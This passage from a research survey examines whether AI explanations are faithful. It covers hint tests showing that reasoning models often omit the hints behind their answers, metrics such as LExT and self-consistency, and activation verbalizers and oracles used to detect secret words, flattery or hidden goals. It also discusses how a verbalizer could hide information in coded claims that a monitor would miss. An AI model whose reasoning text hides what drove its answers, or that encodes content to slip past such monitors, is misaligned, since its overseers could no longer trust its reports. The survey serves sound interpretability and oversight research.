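Precision doesn't depend on what the model computes internally, so an explanation could predict the model's behaviour perfectly and still describe the wrong mechanism. But it would be easy to detect that the classifier relies on the sofa. The explanation "wiry coat" implies that the classifier will still label a terrier on grass "terrier", and anyone can test this with another photograph.

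### Hint tests for reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A hint test checks whether this text mentions something that is known to have influenced the answer:

1. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer.
2. The experimenter asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C.
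3. Among the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option, the score is the share in which the model's text mentions the hint.

If the answer changes in 80 cases and the text mentions the hint in 20 of them, the score is 20/80 = 25%.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. The experimenter can estimate how many by asking again without a hint. If 10 of the 80 changes would have happened by chance, the hint caused about 70. If all 20 mentions are among those 70, the corrected score is 20/70 = 29%.

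Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points across 13 tasks for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one explicitly mentioned the bias.

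Models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned the hints they used more often than other models did, but still omitted many. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hints, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59% for DeepSeek R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

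The two figures for DeepSeek R1 differ by 20 points because the studies used different hints and procedures. Such a score therefore describes a model on a particular set of hints, not its general rate of honesty. All of these models are now several generations old.

A text that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose the 80 changed answers came from 200 questions, and the model never mentioned the hint when its answer stayed the same. Then 180 texts don't mention the hint, and in 60 of these the answer had changed to the hinted option. Inferring that the hint had no influence whenever the text doesn't mention it would be wrong in up to a third of these 180 cases.

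Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the model used it, either. A model might write that a professor prefers C but choose C because of its own calculation. The test also leaves out cases where the hint agreed with the model's original answer, although the model may have relied on the hint there too.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any short text leaves out most of what a network computes. In some of their settings, letting the model generate more text raised the share of hints it mentioned to as much as 90%. The rest of the reasoning may therefore be accurate even when the score is low. The objection matters less to a reader who wants to know about the hint itself, for example when the model copied its answer from a leaked answer key.

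### Scores based on editing the explanation

Self-consistency scores test whether a model's behaviour fits its own explanation. In a version Madsen and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model edits an input so that its prediction should change, then classifies the edited input in a separate session. The explanation passes if the prediction changes as intended.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) edit the explanation instead in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* The model rewrites its explanation with as few changes as possible so that it supports another answer. In a new session, the model receives the original question and the edited explanation. The explanation counts as faithful if the model now gives the other answer.

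This change makes the test much weaker. The prompt has the model consider a paragraph and answer a question about it, so a model that follows any paragraph it is given will pass regardless of its explanation. For example, a model might pick an option because it comes first and then invent a reason. If it later follows an edited version of that reason, the explanation counts as faithful.

Dhaini and colleagues also use a second metric, from a framework by Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*. It averages three scores between 0 and 1:

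- The question-answering score is the share of questions derived from the explanation that the explanation can answer.
- Counterfactual stability is another test of whether the answer changes after the explanation has been rewritten to support a different one.
- Contextual faithfulness tests whether the model recognizes that it lacks information after the removal of five important keywords. If it doesn't recognize this when all five are missing, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the share of cases in which it reports a lack of information when a single keyword is missing.

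With values of 1, 1 and 0.4, an explanation would score 0.80.

Contextual faithfulness rewards models that rarely give a definite answer. Shailya and colleagues tested six models on two sets of medical questions. On one set, Meditron had the second-highest score, 0.589, which they attribute to its tendency to answer "Unknown" by default. Dhaini and colleagues' version removes the keywords only from the explanation and leaves the question complete. A model that can answer correctly from the question alone can still do so, and it then scores 0.

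Shailya and colleagues also combine faithfulness F and plausibility P by taking their harmonic mean, 2PF / (P + F). If faithfulness stays at 0.4 and plausibility rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the harmonic mean rises from 0.44 to 0.55. An explanation can therefore appear more trustworthy without being more faithful.

### Questions derived from the explanation itself

The question-answering score is the least convincing part of this metric. It is computed in two steps:

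1. A language model writes several questions based on the explanation.
2. The model under test receives each question with the explanation and decides whether the explanation contains the answer.

If the explanation answers four of five questions, the score is 0.80.

Suppose a model has to choose where people keep spare blankets. It picks "cupboard" because that option comes first, but its explanation is that people keep bedding in cupboards because cupboards are dry. The questions might be "Where do people keep bedding?" and "Why are cupboards suitable?" The explanation answers both, so it scores 1, although it doesn't mention the real cause of the choice.

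The score measures whether the explanation contains the information that someone took from it. The calculation doesn't use the model's prediction or its behaviour on any other input, so the score would be the same if the model had chosen another option. Dhaini and colleagues' instructions make the test nearly circular, because they ask for questions that the explanation can answer. The same model also writes the questions and judges the answers.

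The scores in Shailya and colleagues' experiments were nevertheless low, from 0.114 to 0.512. A larger model, Llama 70B, wrote the questions, and the smaller models under test judged whether the explanations answered them. Low scores could come from incoherent explanations, questions that went beyond the text, or poor judgement by the smaller models. None of these would show that an explanation misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

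This score makes up a third of the metric, so an explanation that fails both other tests can still get 0.33 for being readable. Questions about the model's behaviour, as in a test of counterfactual simulatability, would be more informative. For example, an experimenter could use the explanation to predict whether the model would still choose "cupboard" if that option came last, and then run the model to check.

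### Faithfulness scores and in-context learning

In-context learning means that a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations make these examples more useful. They used four models and six tasks, and each prompt contained six examples that the model had previously answered wrongly. The table gives average accuracy when they chose the examples at random:

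| Task | No explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 0.791 | 0.753 | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.701 | 0.608 |
| Sarcasm | 0.587 | 0.556 | – | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Boolean logic | 0.671 | 0.877 | – | 0.900 | 0.916 |
| Causal judgement | 0.619 | 0.650 | – | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.724 | 0.690 | – | 0.768 | 0.765 |

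Explanations by GPT-4o mini and o3-mini helped greatly with sarcasm and Boolean logic. On the two tasks with human explanations, no source of explanations improved accuracy by more than 0.01. The models' own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. For mathematics, having the models reason step by step without examples gave an accuracy of 0.809, higher than any of these prompts.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation can help human users without being faithful, and this applies equally when the user is a language model. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini wrote their explanations from the question and the correct answer, so these texts were not meant to describe how another model reached its prediction.

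Dhaini and colleagues then chose the models' own explanations by their faithfulness scores. This table shows the change in average accuracy compared with random choice:

| Explanations chosen | All six tasks | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Highest LExT score | +0.010 | −0.003 |
| Highest self-consistency | +0.009 | +0.011 |
| Lowest LExT score | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Lowest self-consistency | −0.041 | +0.028 |

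When mathematics is excluded, the explanations with the lowest self-consistency were more useful than those with the highest. Most of the loss for explanations with the lowest LExT scores comes from one model on one task, Llama 8B on ECQA, where accuracy fell by 0.55. Dhaini and colleagues rightly conclude that measured faithfulness is not a reliable way to choose explanations.

Two features of the experiment further weaken the link to faithfulness. First, the model had answered every example wrongly, so Dhaini and colleagues had it write a new explanation for the correct answer. The explanations in the prompts were therefore for answers the model had not originally given. Second, choosing explanations also meant choosing their questions. On the five tasks other than mathematics, the questions chosen by high scores raised accuracy by about 0.02 even when the prompt left out the explanations.

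LExT and self-consistency disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 50.4% of cases. To compare them, Dhaini and colleagues converted the LExT scores into yes-or-no labels, with a cut-off meant to select the top quarter of explanations for each task. The cut-off often selected many more, probably because of tied scores. In mathematics, an average of 119 out of 250 explanations (about 48%) passed on LExT but failed on self-consistency, so at least that many must have reached the cut-off.

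LExT and self-consistency agreed no better than chance overall, although both are supposed to measure faithfulness. On average, about 30% of the explanations passed only on LExT and 20% only on self-consistency, so the two metrics disagreed on about 50%. With these shares, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can't be higher than about 0, however many explanations passed or failed both tests.

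Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating such disagreement as measurement uncertainty and acknowledge that neither metric reveals the model's hidden reasoning. The disagreement alone doesn't show which metric is better, but an experimenter could test this by planting a known cause, such as a hint that changes the answer, and checking which metric gives higher scores to explanations that mention it.

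## Scoring text generated from activations

No one knows the correct description of a real network's activations, so researchers have to score a verbalizer's text indirectly. They can ask the verbalizer questions whose answers they already know, measure how well a second model rebuilds the activation from the text, or check the text's claims against the input to the target model (the model under study).

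### Verbalizers trained on questions and answers

Some verbalizers, such as Patchscopes, need no special training. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's prompt, much as SelfIE does. Training usually makes the answers more accurate. LatentQA, a dataset by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, pairs activations with questions that the context answers. In one example, a user tells an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with logical paradoxes.

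Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn from a broader mix of tasks. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe about a million training examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification and the prediction of nearby words. The oracle's own prompt contains a placeholder, where the oracle computes a vector **r**. The software then adds the target model's activation **h**:

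new **r** = **r** + s · |**r**| · **h** / |**h**|

If s is 1, **r** has length 10 and **h** has length 200, the added vector points in the direction of **h** but has length 10, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

The usual score is accuracy on new questions. It only covers properties for which someone can supply answers, and a question can also give the answer away. For example, an oracle asked whether the user is Russian may simply guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%.

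### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need no questions or labelled answers. They consist of two language models:

1. The verbalizer turns an activation **h** into an explanation.
2. The reconstructor turns the explanation alone into an estimate **ĥ** of the activation.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error L:

L = average of |**h** − **ĥ**|²

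The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the variance of the activations around their mean **h̄**:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |**h** − **h̄**|²)

With a variance of 0.40 and an error of 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70.

FVE is stricter than cosine similarity because it measures only the improvement over always predicting the mean activation. The activations have length 1, and if the estimates do too, the squared distance is 2 − 2 · cosine, so an error of 0.12 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.94. But with a variance of 0.40, using the direction of the mean as every estimate would already give an average cosine of 0.77.

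Both models start as copies of the target model. They first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked which features of a text a language model would use to predict the next word. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations with a low reconstruction error, and the final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE rose, so a high FVE doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the explanation.

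### Tests with known answers and hidden codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations also became more informative, using five tasks in which they could predict some of the activation's content. A judge model had to recover this content from the explanation. Scores improved during training for all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were small. Opus 4.6's score on a classification task rose only from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6's autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks, so an autoencoder with a higher FVE than another model's isn't necessarily more informative.

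They acknowledge that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that an explanation contains information beyond the input text.

A verbalizer could also raise its FVE by hiding information in features of the text that readers ignore, such as the order of the points. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured the change in FVE. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow over training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but condensing also removes real content.

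These results are good evidence against codes based on wording or order, but they can't rule out a code in the claims themselves. For example, a verbalizer might write "Berlin" for every text about Paris and "Madrid" for every text about Rome. A reconstructor could learn this rule, and translating the explanation into French would preserve it.

### The truth of individual claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had their judge model check the claims in Opus 4.6's explanations against the input text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about named entities or specific details. According to a later replication study, the rates were 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation gave the correct theme but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

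Two ways of identifying the true claims were tested. The first ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a text. Claims that appeared at several of these positions were more likely to be true. The second deleted one claim at a time and measured the reconstruction error. For example, if deleting a claim raises the error from 0.12 to 0.16, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so the reconstructor was using that claim. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

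Repetition and deletion can help a reader decide which claims to trust. But the test of truth covers only claims about the input, and the main reason to use a verbalizer is to get other kinds of claims, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick.

### Steering with edited explanations

Claims about plans and beliefs need an intervention. Given the first line of a couplet, in which a man grabs a carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference Δ between the two outputs to the original activation:

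new **h** = **h** + α · |**h**| · Δ / |Δ|

At a strength α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Fully replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6.

This experiment doesn't prove that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit". The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may promote that word in any context.

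A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector. Neither word names a number, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

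### Good reconstruction from false claims

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how much the truth of the explanations depends on the warm start. One version used ordinary summaries as warm-start texts, and the other used texts that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim against its text, with partial credit.

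| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made true claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Training reduced the ordinary version's rate of true claims by nearly two thirds.

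Explanations with false claims can still produce good reconstructions because the reconstructor relies on regular differences between explanations, whether or not the claims are true. In the swapped-cities example, every claim about the location is false, but the reconstructor can still recover the right city. A test on Qwen3.6-27B suggests that real autoencoders do something similar. A judge found about 90% of the specific claims in the explanations unsupported by the text. Yet replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topics and style.

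A few true details may also be enough. Even when told to write only false statements, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training removed useless text. When every warm-start summary ended with the same sentence about destroying Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 of about 780 training steps, because it took up some of the limited space and gave the reconstructor no information. The reward does not discourage false details that are systematic, since the reconstructor can use them.

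The replication used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Its exact rates don't apply to larger models. Opus 4.6's autoencoder made true claims far more often, although its FVE was only 0.61. The comparison still shows that FVE can't be used to measure truth.

### Separate scores for information, support and writing

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use a judge model to score three properties separately:

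- Utility is how well the judge can answer questions from the explanation alone. The questions ask about properties of the text, which of ten continuations is the real one, and whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.
- Assertion risk is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.
- Writing defects are unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages, counted per explanation.

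They also test whether an explanation is specific to its text. Suppose the text is "Alice lent Bob a book", and the question is who lent the book. The judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with the correct explanation and 0.2 with the explanation for "Bob lent Alice a book". The score is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. An explanation that mentions only a loan would score 0, because it fits both texts equally well.

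For the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released, the judge picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time (utility), but 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted (assertion risk). Both figures can be high because a correct theme is often enough for the judge to choose among ten continuations. Assertion risk was 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, so 7.4% of its claims were supported, close to the replication's 7.6%.

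Lek and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on three open models. An index that averages assertion risk and writing defects rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. The specificity score also rose, so the explanations became more informative but less reliable.

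The reconstruction reward can also fail to credit a correct and informative explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly states that it is horizontal. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation doesn't improve the average reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

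Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation. For example, if the noisy copy fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" in the explanation identifies (1, 0) as the right one, which reduces the reconstruction error. The reward covers many noise levels.

| Target model | Reward | Right continuation | Assertion risk | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
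| Qwen2.5-7B | Reconstruction | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Reconstruction | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Reconstruction | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims with little loss of utility, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward doesn't check claims against the text either.

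A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In an informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, the reward included the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the input. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed almost the same (0.413 and 0.419), so that level of reconstruction did not require the false details.

The added reward only checks for exact matches, so a verbalizer could improve its score by repeating words from the input. Lek and colleagues object that supervision from the source text would make explanations depart from what the activation alone contains. Such a reward makes explanations more accurate about the input, but it may not make them more accurate about the model.

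### Input-only and inversion baselines

An input-only baseline is a model that answers the same test from the original text, without any activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied it to a test from earlier work on verbalizers. The test has six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses. The target model, the verbalizer and the baseline all came from the same language model. These are the average accuracies:

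| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input-only baseline | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer gained nothing from the activations on average, although it beat the baseline on some questions. On Llama, for example, it named an athlete's sport correctly more often (0.84 compared with 0.76). The test can't show whether the verbalizer ignored what the target model had computed, because the question and the input are enough to answer correctly.

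An input-only baseline receives the exact text, which a verbalizer never does. Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain the scores. They trained an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activations, and a language model answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. When the text was reconstructed from the activations of all tokens at one layer, the language model's average accuracy was 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer's. A verbalizer could likewise recover the text internally and then answer from its own general knowledge.

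With a single token's activation, the best inversion result averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and counted as correct if any of them was right. With an answer from only one layer, its accuracy was about 0.10.

### When the two models know different things

A better test uses facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, then had verbalizers without this training name each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a name could suggest a country. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used invented names and attributes. Averaged over the six attributes, the accuracies on Llama were:

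| Version | Input-only baseline | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Everything invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained verbalizer did well only when it could guess the answer from the name. When it was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was giving typical associations instead of the facts the target model had learned.

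In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the invented biographies and applied it to a target model that had never been trained on them. The verbalizer's accuracy averaged 0.27, although the target model's activations could not contain the answers. When both models had learned the facts, accuracy averaged 0.24, so the target model's knowledge made no visible difference. Guessing explains part of both scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

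These tests don't prove that the verbalizers missed information present in the activations. A model can learn that someone likes a certain food without representing it every time the person's name appears. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have contained little usable information about the attributes. In the fully invented version, the verbalizer would also have had to produce answers it had never encountered. All the models had about 8 billion parameters.

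On another task, verbalizers were shown to convey information missing from the input. Torrielli and colleagues used target models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "blue", without ever writing it. Four oracles received activations from prompts such as "Hint me", which don't contain the word. Because there were 20 possible words, no method could average more than 5% accuracy without activations. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the model and the method. The secret words were ordinary ones that the oracles had already learned, which may explain why verbalizing worked here and failed on invented names.

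The natural language autoencoder paper reports a similar success that is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fake documents about an Oxford study of errors in automated graders. The explanations sometimes named the study, even when the prompt didn't mention it and the autoencoder's training text didn't include the documents. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so the knowledge could have come from its own weights rather than the activations. Running the verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this, because any mention of the study would then be coming from the verbalizer.

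### AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) presents *AObench*, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles designed to limit the benefit of reconstructing the input. One test gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers change appropriately. In others, the oracle must identify a secret word, predict the answer the model would give if interrupted, or judge whether the model is about to revise its reasoning. Separate scores measure false details and vague answers.

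An oracle trained with the original method scored 0.244, where 0 is chance level. Several improvements raised the score to 0.435. The largest single gain came from new training questions, which brought the score to 0.310. A language model wrote these questions by splitting a target model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text.

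Bauer and colleagues also found that accuracy can understate what an oracle detects. On a yes-or-no test for flattery, one oracle had an AUC of 0.83 but an accuracy of 0.50, because it almost always answered "No". For example, if an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 for flattering answers and 0.1 for honest ones, it answers "No" every time with a cut-off of 0.5, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly.

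An oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. When an oracle had to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. A model given the full text scored below 2.10. Comparing an oracle that receives one activation with a baseline that receives a whole document can therefore underestimate the oracle.

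Bauer and colleagues warn that judge models give noisy scores to open-ended answers. They once trained an input-only model on the same data and found that it performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't consider the result strong evidence. *AObench* reduces the problem that Li and colleagues identified but doesn't remove it, so each test still needs an input-only baseline.

### Calibration of activation oracles

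An oracle's false answers are as fluent as its true ones, so its users need a measure of confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.2, the ECE is 0.6 · 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.16.

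A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An oracle that is right 22% of the time could state 22% confidence in every answer and have an ECE of 0. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because right and wrong answers would all have the same confidence.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per oracle. Four of them were:

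| Measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Confidence that the oracle states as a number | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. The stated number was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right on only 22% of samples. The fifth measure, which scored the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high", gave a useful signal.

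Forced choice computes the probability of each candidate word and picks the most probable one. This avoids a common failure where the oracle writes a generic word such as "secret". But someone searching for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates, and a list that leaves out the right answer would force the oracle to choose a wrong one.

Agreement among samples can be measured without a list. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree raised accuracy to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of cases. Agreement can't reveal errors that the oracle makes consistently, such as always guessing a person's country from the name.

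### Example texts that the target model can check

A verbalizer can also write an example instead of a description. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write text that produces a given direction **v** in the target model. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between **v** and the activation at any of the last 16 tokens of the text. Anyone can check an example by running the target model on it, without a judge or a reconstructor.

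On new activations from Qwen3.6-27B, the generated examples had an average similarity of 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64, after subtracting the mean activation. The best passage from 10 million tokens of web text averaged 0.60. A judge given eight examples identified the concept behind a direction from ten options 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% when given explanations from a natural language autoencoder. On a second set of directions, the judge was right 83.7% of the time with the examples and 85.7% with the autoencoder's explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant.

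The reader still has to interpret a checked example. If a sentence about a terrier on a sofa activates a direction, the cause might be the dog, the sofa or the indoor scene. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that batches of eight examples activated 89% of sparse-autoencoder features they had not trained on. But a language model wrote worse descriptions of the features from these examples than from ordinary passages in a large text collection. The generated examples were less varied, which makes it harder to tell which part of a text activates the feature.
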